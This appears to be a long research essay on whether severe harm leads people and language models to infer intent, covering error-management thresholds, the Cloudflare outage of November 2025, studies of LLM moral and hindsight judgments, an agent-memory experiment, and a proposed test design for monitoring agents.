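If *F* and *M* are both 10, the supplier should retaliate only if it thinks an attack more likely than not. If *M* rises to 90, the threshold falls to 10%. Suppose other evidence, such as a commercial rivalry, has led the supplier to put the chance of an attack at 15%, and the length of the outage does not change that estimate. The supplier would retaliate after an outage with an *M* of 90 but not after one with an *M* of 10. An observer might conclude that the worse outage had made the supplier more suspicious, although its estimate was 15% both times.

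McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive an equivalent threshold, 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is how many times worse one mistake is than the other (here *M*/*F*). They also show that the threshold falls fastest when the two mistakes are almost equally bad. With *F* at 10, raising *M* from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%, but raising it from 80 to 90 lowers it only from 11% to 10%. In their model, people choose the better option more often when more depends on it, but not always. An observer exactly at the threshold retaliates half the time, and one somewhat below it still retaliates sometimes.

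Their main example is George Clooney in a bar. Missing an opportunity is so much worse for him than getting slapped in the face that he would approach any woman he thought had at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he correctly believes the chance is 2%, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. His behaviour looks absurdly overconfident even though his beliefs are accurate.

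McKay and Efferson intend this as a criticism of error management theory. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that when one kind of mistake was consistently worse than another during human evolution, natural selection should have favoured judgments biased towards the less serious mistake. People who treated every rustle in the grass as a predator would have survived more often than those who waited for proof. McKay and Efferson reply that accurate beliefs combined with cautious behaviour would do just as well, so biased beliefs need a further explanation, namely that evolution could not produce minds that form accurate beliefs in every case. They also object that researchers often infer a biased belief from biased behaviour. In a slightly richer version of their model, people become more likely to avoid the worse mistake if they think they are more likely to be in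 a position to make it, if they think it more serious, or if they become surer that one mistake is worse than the other. A researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which of these has changed. To find out whether the supplier's managers believe in an attack or merely fear one, a researcher would have to ask separately how probable they think an attack is and how they would respond, and even their estimate of the probability may be too high for the reason Harris and colleagues give.

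*M* depends on future harm, because the supplier can't undo the day it has lost. A long outage raises *M* only if it indicates how much harm the next attack would do. If the supplier has since repaired its standby server, the next attack would probably cause a one-minute outage, and the lost day gives it no reason to lower its threshold. The supplier may have other reasons to respond to the lost day, such as a claim for compensation, but those don't depend on intent.

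*F* may also grow with severity. After a day-long outage the supplier is likely to consider harsher measures, and a false accusation does more harm when it concerns a catastrophe than when it concerns a nuisance. If *F* rises from 10 to 90 along with *M*, the threshold stays at 50%, so severity lowers it only when *M* grows faster than *F*. If *F* rises to 270 while *M* is 90, the threshold becomes 75%. An observer who thinks there is a 51% chance of attack should then hold back, even though an attack is more likely than an accident.

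The supplier can also look for a response with a small *F*, such as suspending the agent's access until an engineer has read the logs. The loss might be 1 if the outage was an accident. With *M* at 90, suspension is worthwhile if the probability of attack is above about 1.1%, so the 5% base rate alone would justify it. The supplier can do this without accusing anybody and can reverse it within hours.

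### Whether the worst accidents look most like attacks

If severity makes observers suspect an attack, the accidents that do the most harm should be the ones they are most likely to misread. The argument has four steps:

1. When the cause of an event is unclear, observers think an attack more probable the worse the harm.
2. They do so even when the event was in fact an accident.
3. Nothing else about severe accidents, such as a clear cause or a thorough investigation, removes the extra suspicion.
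4. So the worse an accident is, the more likely observers are to read it as an attack.

The argument holds even for an unbiased observer. In the original example, an observer who knows the exact base rate and severity pattern, and calls an outage an attack when the probability exceeds 50%, would mistake all the severe accidents for attacks and none of the other accidents. Better reasoning from the same evidence would not prevent these errors, because an observer who knows only the severity can't tell the 10 severe attacks from the 9.5 severe accidents.

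That observer is careful, though, and follows a strict cut-off. Suppose instead that observers call an outage an attack in proportion to the probability that it is one, so that they misread 51% of severe accidents and 3% of minor ones. Out of 1,000 outages, they would misread about 5 severe accidents, 13 moderate ones and 24 minor ones. Severe accidents would be the most likely to be misread, but most misread accidents would be minor because minor accidents are so common.

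The evidence for the first step is mixed. The step is reasonable if attacks are more severe than accidents, but the telecom figures don't clearly show that they are. When chance determines the severity, a rational observer would not become more suspicious, but ordinary observers may. Responses to LeBoeuf and Norton's story of the crashed computer weakly suggest this. Most experiments in which participants knew the actor's state of mind found that severity had little or no effect on judgments of intent, so the argument can apply only when observers don't know the actor's state of mind.

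The second step is sound if an accident and an attack look alike, but many of the worst accidents have causes that nobody could mistake for an attack. In 2024, for example, floods caused the loss of about 40 million user hours per incident, more than any other technical cause in the telecom reports. The argument is more plausible for failures inside complex software, where the people affected can see the damage long before the cause.

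Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks, had such a failure on 18 November 2025. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Prince (2025), called it the company's worst outage since 2019. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file its machines used to identify bots, and the software that routed traffic failed when it read the larger file. Staff at first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic.

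Prince gives three reasons why staff mistook the outage for an attack, and its scale is not among them. First, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because a query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the result was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered. Second, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence, so some staff thought somebody was attacking both. Third, a botnet called Aisuru had recently carried out a series of large attacks, which gave staff a reason to think another was more likely. These were sensible things to consider, and a smaller outage with the same symptoms might have misled them too. The case therefore shows that a very severe accident can look like an attack, but not that its severity was the reason.

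### More thorough investigations

One objection to the third step is that people investigate disasters more thoroughly than minor mishaps. They should therefore correct most of their mistakes about disasters, but they may never correct a mistake about a one-minute outage. At Cloudflare, for example, the first errors reached customers at 11:28, and by 13:37 staff were confident that the file was responsible. The company published a detailed explanation the same day.

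Whether severe accidents stay misread as intentional more often than lesser ones depends on how many mistakes investigators correct. If observers misread 51% of severe accidents and 3% of minor ones, and nobody corrects the mistakes about minor ones, investigators would have to correct about 94% of the misread severe accidents to make severe accidents less likely than minor ones to stay misread. If observers misread 15% of moderate accidents, and nobody corrects those mistakes either, investigators would have to correct only about 71% of the misread severe accidents to make them less likely than moderate ones to stay misread.

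Good records could easily achieve this. If the logs contain evidence that is 100 times as probable after an accident as after an attack, the probability of attack falls from 51% to about 1%. An observer who had counted the severity twice and reached 95% would still be at about 17% after reading the same logs, well above the 10% threshold for retaliation when *F* is 10 and *M* is 90. Double counting is therefore a more lasting problem than a high but correct initial suspicion.

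A thorough investigation can still be inaccurate. The disaster may have destroyed the records, and investigators under pressure to find a culprit may look mainly for incriminating evidence, as most of the participants did when they chose testimony about the shooting of the young athletes. Some of the best-investigated events, including the explosion of the *Maine*, remain unexplained.

An accurate investigation helps only if people wait for its results. Severe harm adds pressure to act quickly, and observers who expect the next attack to be just as severe will accept weaker evidence before acting. Cloudflare's staff took two hours to find their mistake, and in that time they could have blocked an innocent customer or accused a rival.

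## Whether trained AI systems show the effect

Cloudflare's staff had to rule out an attack themselves, but a company can now give part of that job to a language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can read logs and suggest a cause within seconds. If such models tend to attribute the worst harms to intent, they could make the same mistake in many companies at once. Developers don't program a language model to judge intent in a particular way, so any tendency to do this would come from its training or from the text it processes during a task.

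### How a system could acquire it

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on example answers and people's ratings until it answers questions the way they want.

Training text alone could teach a model the effect. Within two days of the sinking of the *Maine*, the *New York Journal* blamed an enemy. A model trained on many such reports learns that words like "sabotage" often follow a large death toll. This association is partly accurate, because some disasters are attacks. But if newspapers write more about attacks than about equally destructive accidents, the model learns the proportions in the coverage rather than the real ones.

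Training on human ratings could also produce the effect. Suppose raters compare two answers about the faulty command, one stern and one mild. They may prefer the stern answer after a day-long outage and the mild one after a one-minute outage. Developers often train a second model to predict such preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The language model would learn to judge the sender more harshly as the damage grows, even if no rater considered what the sender intended.

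A system can also learn from rewards that depend only on results. Suppose a monitoring agent labels each outage an "attack", which cuts off the sender, or an "accident", which does not. It loses points if it cuts off an innocent sender. If it lets an attacker continue, it loses points equal to the damage from the next attack. As in the supplier's decision about retaliation, cutting off the sender is justified at a lower probability of attack when the next attack would do more damage. An agent that expects damaging attacks to follow long outages will therefore need less evidence to label a long outage an attack. Someone who takes the label as an estimate of intent will see a severity effect, although the agent's probabilities may be correct.

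Rewarding results also reinforces lucky choices. Luck averages out over thousands of runs, but some decisions are based on only a few runs. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites work on automatically improving the software around an agent, in which a revision can be adopted because of one lucky run.

An agent that keeps notes on its own work is less protected against luck, because it may write a lesson after a single event. After the day-long outage it might write that the sender is dangerous, and after the one-minute outage that the sender made a typing error. The agent's later sessions would then read different accounts of the same act.

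### Too many attacks in the training data

A model can overrate intent without any human bias in its training if attacks are more common in its training data than where it is used. Developers who want a model to tell attacks from accidents often train it on equal numbers of each, because a model trained on 95% accidents can score well by always answering "accident". Suppose the supplier then uses the balanced model. Attacks made up half of its training examples, but they cause only 5% of the supplier's outages.

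The table shows the same calculation for the supplier's outages with both base rates. A severe outage is still 20 times as likely after an attack as after an accident.

| Outage | Probability of attack if 5% of outages are attacks | Probability of attack if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3% | 36% |
| Moderate | 15% | 77% |
| Severe | 51% | 95% |

The model has learned correctly how strongly severity indicates an attack, but its base rate is wrong, which makes its odds of an attack 19 times too high for every outage. If it reports an attack whenever its estimated probability is above 50%, it will report 120 of every 1,000 outages, 95 of them accidents. With the right base rate, it would report only the 19 or 20 severe outages, about half of which are accidents. Most of the additional false alarms are moderate outages, where the model also overestimates the probability of an attack the most,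 by 62 percentage points. A developer who knows both base rates can correct the error by dividing the model's odds by 19.

Training data could also distort how much weight a model gives to severity. If the people who wrote the examples gave the attacks dramatic endings and the accidents trivial ones, the model would learn to treat severe harm as much stronger evidence of an attack than it is. Correcting for the base rate would not remove that error.

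### The chairman's story as a test for machines

Researchers first tested language models with questionnaires written for people. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, collecting 100 answers from each model in most experiments. One used Knobe's story about the chairman. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm to the environment intentional and never called the benefit intentional. Among Knobe's participants, 82% called the harm intentional and 23% called the benefit intentional. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference. Philosophers had discussed the story in print for twenty years, so the models' training text may well have included both the story and the usual answers.

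Two other projects from that period used less famous stories. *MoCa* (2023), by Allen Nie and colleagues, collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they gave different weight than people did to factors such as whether the harm was avoidable. In 2024 Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues generated moral dilemmas from templates and gave them to people, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both people and models gave higher ratings of intention when the harm was a means to the actor's goal than when it was a side effect. The distinction is sound because an actor who needs the harm to reach his goal is aiming at it.

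Those models are several generations old. Researchers have since begun to look inside downloadable models to find where a tendency arises. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, which helps to distinguish what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning.

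Raimondi and colleagues used 80 short stories about side effects, 40 harmful and 40 beneficial. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. They collected 283 ratings of each story from each version of each model, varying the randomness of the answers. They measured the Knobe effect as the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

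| Model | Effect before fine-tuning | Harmful, after fine-tuning | Beneficial, after fine-tuning | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
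| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The effect was close to zero in most of the pretrained models and appeared in all six after fine-tuning. In an earlier study that used 20 of the same stories, 22 people showed an effect of 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models were well above that figure, and the Llama and Mistral models showed about half the human effect. Raimondi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models often amplify human biases.

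This result is only weak evidence that the effect comes from human labels and ratings rather than human text, because pretrained models have learned only to continue text and are poor at answering questionnaires. Their average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, whether the side effect was good or bad. A model whose ratings barely depended on the story would produce the same pattern, even if its training text were full of the effect. Raimondi and colleagues think that the pretrained models had already picked up a weak form of the asymmetry and that fine-tuning strengthened it. They could not tell which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, the example answers or the ratings.

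### Where in the network the effect arises

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers that represents the text. Raimondi and colleagues compared these numbers for harmful and beneficial stories. The numbers hardly differed at any layer in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models they differed clearly in the middle and later layers, which tend to represent meaning rather than grammar.

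They then tried to remove the effect. They ran the same story through a model's pretrained and fine-tuned versions, replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's, and let the fine-tuned version finish. They did this for each layer in turn. At the layer where this worked best, the effect fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

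Replacing the numbers at layer 11 discards everything the fine-tuned model had computed up to that point. The test therefore shows that the later layers don't produce the effect without that earlier work, but not that the bias is located in one layer. The removal may also be less complete on new stories, because layer 11 was chosen for having the best result among dozens of layers.

The replacement lowered the models' average scores on four general tests by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from 53% to 59%. Gemma also lost about five points on TruthfulQA. The replacement seems to undo some of the fine-tuning in general, including parts that developers would want to keep.

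Raimondi and colleagues call the effect a bias. But Bill knew about the deaths in advance, so a model that gives him a high rating may only be using "intentionally" as many ordinary speakers do.

### Less malice than people see

Other evidence suggests that models are not overly suspicious. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models why someone had acted, and the models inferred less ill will than people did.

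In Wu and Shi's main story, a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it inside the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Twelve statements describe possible motives of four kinds: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or embarrass the colleague. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the statements on a six-point scale. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to Gemma 4, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and simulated 200 respondents for each version of the story.

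Gemma rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When the physician reported the fraud, it rated his self-interest about a point lower than people did and his concern for others about a point higher. Four recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, also gave lower ratings for both selfish and hostile motives whenever he reported it, though some of the differences were small. So did the five models in the researchers' earlier study.

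A model may have learned not to report malice that it detects. To test this, Wu and Shi trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal numbers. They put the probe readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, from 0 for texts that state the opposite motive to 1 for texts that state the motive itself. When the physician reported the fraud to the authorities, the wish to harm scored 0.16 on the probes and 0.01 in the model's ratings, a difference that was not significant. When the story stated outright that he wanted to harm his colleague, the probe reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Gemma can therefore represent malice, but it represented little in this physician without that statement. The model's ratings of his good motives, however, were well above the probe readings.

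The most useful result for the supplier's problem came from answers in the model's own words. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, a hostile motive appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers and 0% to 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair instead, it was 0% to 7%.

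The study shows that AI ratings differ from people's, but not that they are wrong, because people's ratings don't establish the truth about a fictional physician. Most readers also admire the physician for exposing fraud. A model might judge a stranger whose command stopped a booking system less charitably.

If it did, it would start from too low a base rate and overlook many real attacks, which is the opposite of the error that balanced training data produces. A general-purpose assistant and a specialised attack detector could therefore give very different answers about the same outage, for reasons that have little to do with how bad it was.

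### Intention, anger and blame

Malle and Alicke agree that judgments of intent influence blame, but disagree about whether blame also influences judgments of intent. Researchers can test this more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can change the model's internal numbers and see the effect on its judgments.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, did this for the direction that Malle proposes. They wrote and collected stories in which several people share in a harm, and two psychologists graded each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building anyway. The benchmark has 7,639 questions, limited to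 those on which both psychologists agreed.

Grok 4.3, the best of 32 models, gave exactly the same grade as the psychologists 58% of the time. The researchers also trained probes on five smaller open models to detect whether a story's character had acted intentionally, had foreseen the outcome and had a duty to prevent it, among other things. The probes detected intention and duty best, with nearly 90% accuracy in three of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. Shifting a model's internal activations towards "intentional" or "had a duty" raised its grades for responsibility and blame, and shifting them the other way lowered both. This held in all five models when the shift was made at the right depth in the network. Shifting the activations for foresight had less consistent effects.

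So models carry information about intention and use it when they assign blame, as people do according to the path model. But "intention" here means only that the character acted deliberately, whether or not he wanted the harm, so the agent that sent the faulty command acted intentionally in every version of the story. The study also did not test whether strengthening the model's representation of harm or blame makes it attribute more intent.

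Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, came closer to Alicke's idea by inducing an emotion and measuring blame. Their main model was a small version of Qwen3, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They induced anger either by telling the model to take on an angry persona or by adding numbers that represent anger to its internal state. The angry versions assigned harsher punishments in stories about crimes and civil wrongs. Across the study's tasks, models that reasoned before answering reproduced the emotional shifts seen in people more closely than models that answered at once. Telling the model to be angry sometimes produced an extreme version of what people do, perhaps because the model was working out how an angry person ought to behave.

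In a separate test without induced emotion, Qwen3 gave stronger condemnation in stories where it judged the harm to be greater. This fits the human pattern but does not isolate the effect of severity, because each story describes a different act, and worse acts usually do more harm and also deserve more condemnation. The researchers also did not test whether severe harm makes a model's answers angrier. Under Alicke's theory, the effect of anger on punishment could matter for accidents only if it does.

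A model's answer also depends on who tells the story and how. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts on disputes posted on Reddit for strangers to judge changed with the point of view of the story and with cues such as a remark that most people blamed the narrator. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models to choose between keeping and breaking a moral rule. They then spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, or described the victims' suffering vividly. Both changes were meant to leave the outcomes the same, but most models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

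These were choices about what to do, not judgments of someone else's mind, but they suggest a problem for anyone who asks a model to explain an outage. A supplier that has lost two customers will describe the outage from the victim's side and in strong terms, so the model may respond to that description as well as to the damage.

A biased judgment of intent might not lead to a biased decision. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people gave similar ratings of patients' responsibility for their own harmful behaviour, but the models' healthcare decisions did not follow those ratings. Similarly, a model that rates a day-long outage as highly intentional might still recommend the same cautious response as it would after a one-minute outage. Researchers would have to measure both the rating and the recommendation, as they would for the supplier's managers.

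### Models that know the ending

The evidence that language models show hindsight bias is stronger than the evidence about intent. Almeida and colleagues also tested their models on Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on hindsight and legal responsibility, the source of the strawberry farmer story. According to Nakayashiki, the models showed much larger effects than people did.

An effect measured in standard deviations can look larger in models than in people partly because models' answers vary less. In the chairman's story, the models' ratings of blame for the harm had an average standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.32 for the human ratings. If the outcome of a story raised ratings by half a point in both groups, the effect would be about 1.7 standard deviations among the models and 0.4 among people. Almeida and colleagues attribute the models' exaggerated effects across their results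 partly to this uniformity.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used 30,000 tests about business decisions to check 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. In each test, a model separately answers two nearly identical tasks that differ in the feature that should trigger the bias. They found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. Nakayashiki also mentions a 2026 study in which models changed their medical judgments when they saw a patient's complete timeline.

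Unlike Fischhoff's students, a language model may also know how an event ended even if the question leaves the ending out. Someone can tell a model that it is September 2008, give it the economic data of the time and ask for trading ideas, but its training text described the crash that followed. *HindsightBench* (2026) proposes a way to measure this leak and applies it to 15 models from seven developers. It cites a study of trading agents based on language models whose risk-adjusted returns fell by half for dates after their training data ended, when the agents could no longer draw on information about what had happened.

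An investigator who asks a model whether the crew of the *Vincennes* was careless may therefore get an answer influenced by the 290 deaths, even if she describes only what the crew could see. This would be hard to detect, because the answer might not mention the deaths. The problem is smaller for a new outage at an obscure supplier, which the training text cannot contain, and for unpublished invented stories.

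### What an agent writes after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* tests whether one chance outcome can affect an agent's later decisions through its own notes. Nakayashiki built 256 simulated workplaces, each with a recurring task such as sending invoices and two tools that could do it. A log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, which either worked or failed with a temporary error. Nakayashiki designed the workplaces so that one more result could not make the worse tool the better choice.

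A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, using an instruction from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. A new session of the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. In other trials, instead of that lesson, the session read an irrelevant note or the lesson the model had written after the opposite result. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers.

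When the better tool had failed by chance and the new session read the lesson from that failure, it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. It did so 0.4% of the time with either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success. The sessions saw the same log and the same report of the failure, so the difference came from the note. The lesson had this effect only when the session also read that the previous run had failed. When it instead read that the run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time with the same lesson.

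Some of those choices were defensible. In half of the simulated workplaces, failures were independent, one-off events, according to a log. Nakayashiki's main measure of the effect was 4.2 percentage points in those workplaces, and switching tools was clearly a mistake. The measure was 18.1 points in the other half, but there the new session could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. Hedden's argument about hindsight applies here too, since a failure is some evidence about a tool's reliability unless the observer already knows the odds.

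Lessons written after the worse tool succeeded by chance, however, changed the next choice by only about 0.2 points on the same measure, which was not distinguishable from zero. If this holds outside the simulation, agents that keep notes would be more likely to abandon good choices after bad luck than to adopt bad ones after good luck.

Six of the eleven models, including ones from Google, xAI and DeepSeek, showed the effect, which reached 35 points in one of them. In the other five (three Claude models and two GPT models), it was below 10 points. Nakayashiki calls these comparisons between models exploratory. Each model wrote the lessons that it later read, so the experiment can't show whether the less affected models wrote better lessons or read bad ones more sceptically.

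Two changes to the instruction reduced the problem. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. It lowered the rate of bad choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after both successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither met the standard that Nakayashiki had set in advance for every affected model.

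The agents in this experiment judged tools, which have no intentions, and every failure had the same consequence, a rerun by hand. But the same mechanism could affect a judgment about a sender. If a monitoring agent wrote after the day-long outage that the sender was hostile, a later session might read that note alongside the record of the outage and treat the two as separate pieces of evidence, counting the severity twice.

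### Severity by itself

None of these studies gives a model the same act with two amounts of harm and asks whether the actor intended the harm. The closest studies each vary something else. Raimondi and colleagues compared harms with benefits, as Knobe did. In people, that comparison produces a large difference in intentionality ratings even where more and less severe harms are rated the same. Finding the Knobe effect in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model also shows the severity effect.

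In Wu and Shi's story, both people and Gemma rated the physician's wish to harm highest when the physician went to the press, presumably the version that hurt the colleague most. But going to the press is a different act from telling the clinic, and a physician who chooses it has reason to expect more damage, so a higher rating for malice is sensible.

Known side effects would also be a poor test of whether severity has an effect in some models. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma gave harmful side effects an average of 9.92 out of 10 for intent, so a worse harm could hardly have raised its rating. Gemma's free-text answers in Wu and Shi's study left far more room for an increase, since it almost never mentioned a hostile motive until it read about a grudge. A grudge is evidence about the person who holds it, but the failure of a standby server that the agent knew nothing about is not evidence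 about the agent. If a model became as suspicious after reading about the lost day as Gemma did after reading about the grudge, it would be making the mistake that LeBoeuf and Norton's participants seem to have made about the crashed computer.

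## How to test an AI system for the effect and reduce it

To test a language model for the severity effect, a researcher has to describe the same act to it with different amounts of harm and see whether its judgment of the actor's intent changes. In the story of the faulty command, the model would replace the supplier's investigator, reading a record of the incident and answering questions about the sender.

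### Writing the records

Each record covers the command, what the sender knew at the time, any clue to its purpose and the length of the outage. The researcher varies three features and keeps the rest the same, word for word:

- The outage lasts a minute or a day.
- The clue points to an accident, to an attack or to neither. For an accident, the log shows that the sender meant the command for its own test system but had an outdated address on file. For an attack, the log includes a plan to stop the supplier's bookings. In the unclear version, it includes only the command.
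- Either chance or the sender determines how long the outage lasts. In the chance version, the supplier's standby server starts or fails for reasons that the sender could neither know nor influence. In the chosen version, the command has a setting for how long the system stays locked, and the sender picks a minute or a day.

This makes twelve records for each story. The chance records are the actual test, because only the harm differs between them. The researcher also needs the chosen records, where the act differs too, because a model that ignored severity altogether would look unbiased in the chance records but would miss real evidence. Including records that stop before the outage also helps the researcher tell whether a bad ending raises suspicion or a mild one lowers it.

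The model then answers five questions. How likely is it that the sender wanted the system to stop? Did the sender know that the command could stop it? Would a careful sender have known? How much blame does the sender deserve? What should the supplier do now? Each question needs a fresh session so that one answer can't influence the next. The question about intent uses "wanted" because many people also call a harm intentional when the actor foresaw it but didn't want it.

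*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the same model can look neutral when it picks from a list and biased when it writes freely, or the reverse. A researcher should therefore collect both a probability and an explanation in the model's own words.

### What each result would mean

The table compares a model's answers after a day-long outage with its answers after a one-minute outage.

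| What changes | Chance set the length | The sender chose the length |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed intent rises | Bias | Possibly sound inference |
| Foresight or negligence rises, but not intent | Probably hindsight bias | Possibly sound inference |
| Only blame rises | An outcome effect, and an error if blame should depend only on what the actor controlled | Possibly sound, since the act was worse |
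| Only the response gets harsher | A matter of policy | A matter of policy |
| Nothing changes | No sign of the effect | The model may be ignoring evidence |

If a model ascribes more intent in the chance records, that is a bias only if the record rules out a sender who waited for the standby server to fail. The record should also give the standby's failure rate, because otherwise a model could reasonably infer from a long outage that such failures were common.

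In the chosen records, a day-long lock is evidence of an attack when the log has no other clue, because a sender correcting an order would have no reason to cause one. If the log shows that the sender meant to lock its own test system, the lock no longer suggests an attack. A model that became more suspicious in both cases would be reacting to the damage itself.

Odds are better than percentages for comparing the effect across cases. If a day-long outage doubled the model's odds of an attack in every record, its estimated probability would rise from 50% to 67% in an unclear case, but only from 5% to 9.5% in a likely accident and from 95% to 97.4% in a likely attack. Measured in percentages, the bias would seem to affect mainly ambiguous cases, as Alicke's theory predicts, even though it was equally strong in every record.

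### Systems that only act

A monitoring agent might only block senders or let them continue, without ever reporting whether it believes they are attacking. As in the supplier's decision about retaliation, blocking is the better choice when the odds of an attack exceed *F*/*M*, the loss from acting against an innocent sender divided by the loss from letting an attack pass. The agent may therefore block more senders after long outages either because it thinks an attack is more likely or because it expects a larger *M*.

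To separate the two, a researcher can tell the agent that the supplier has repaired its standby server, so any further outage will last a minute. *M* is then the same after a long outage as after a short one. The researcher can also have the agent sort incidents into a security queue and a maintenance queue, with the same fixed penalty for either mistake. If the agent still treats day-long outages differently, the harm from future attacks can't explain it, though the agent may be repeating a habit it learned when that harm did differ.

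The researcher can also vary *F* to find the point at which the agent stops blocking. Suppose *M* is 10, and the agent blocks senders when *F* is below 2.5 after a one-minute outage, but when *F* is below 10 after a day-long outage. Its implied odds are 1 to 4 in the first case and even in the second, so its implied probability rises from 20% to 50%. The researcher can calculate the fourfold rise in odds without knowing *M*, provided *M* is the same in both cases.

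Nakayashiki likewise measured agents' choices rather than their stated beliefs. One of his control notes told the agent, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool. This had a substantial effect on only four of the eleven models. But two of the models that ignored the note, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, chose the worse tool more often after reading their own lessons from an unlucky failure. So a monitoring agent could ignore a crude instruction to treat every sender as hostile and still have a severity bias. The experiment made over 120,000 requests and cost $543, so the expense of running models is rarely a reason to keep such a test small.

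### How many cases

Suppose a model calls the unclear, one-minute outage intentional in 30% of cases, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 40%. The usual formula for the number of independent cases in each cell (each combination of features) is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 30% and 40%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 cases per cell. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take only about 90, but a rise to 35% would take nearly 1,400. LeBoeuf and Norton had 129 participants in total, but by the same formula they would have needed about 120 per version to reliably detect a shift as large as the one they reported for the crashed computer.

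The researcher also has to decide in advance which comparison matters most. Two sources of severity, three kinds of clue and five questions give 30 comparisons between minor and severe outages. Even if the model had no bias, one or two of them would probably be significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this and calculate sample sizes. To conclude that there is no effect, the researcher must set in advance the smallest shift that would matter, perhaps five percentage points, and show that the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, along with a check that two samples from the same model don't appear to differ.

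### Why repeated answers are not new cases

Asking the model about each of ten stories 35 times gives 350 answers, but not 350 independent cases. If one story happens to make the sender look sinister, it will do so all 35 times.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variation in a model's answers into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second kind. In one of his examples, a third of the variation is between questions. With that share, the 350 answers to the ten stories would give about as much information as 28 independent answers, and more repetition could never raise that number above 30.

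Rewording a story doesn't produce an independent case either, so *A Calibrated Instrument* treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit. It cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once he accounted for several questions sharing a passage. Raimondi and colleagues noted that their 283 ratings per story did not represent 283 independent agents, but their significance test still treated the 283 runs as its units. The test is therefore better evidence of how the models would rate the same 80 stories again than of how they would rate new ones.

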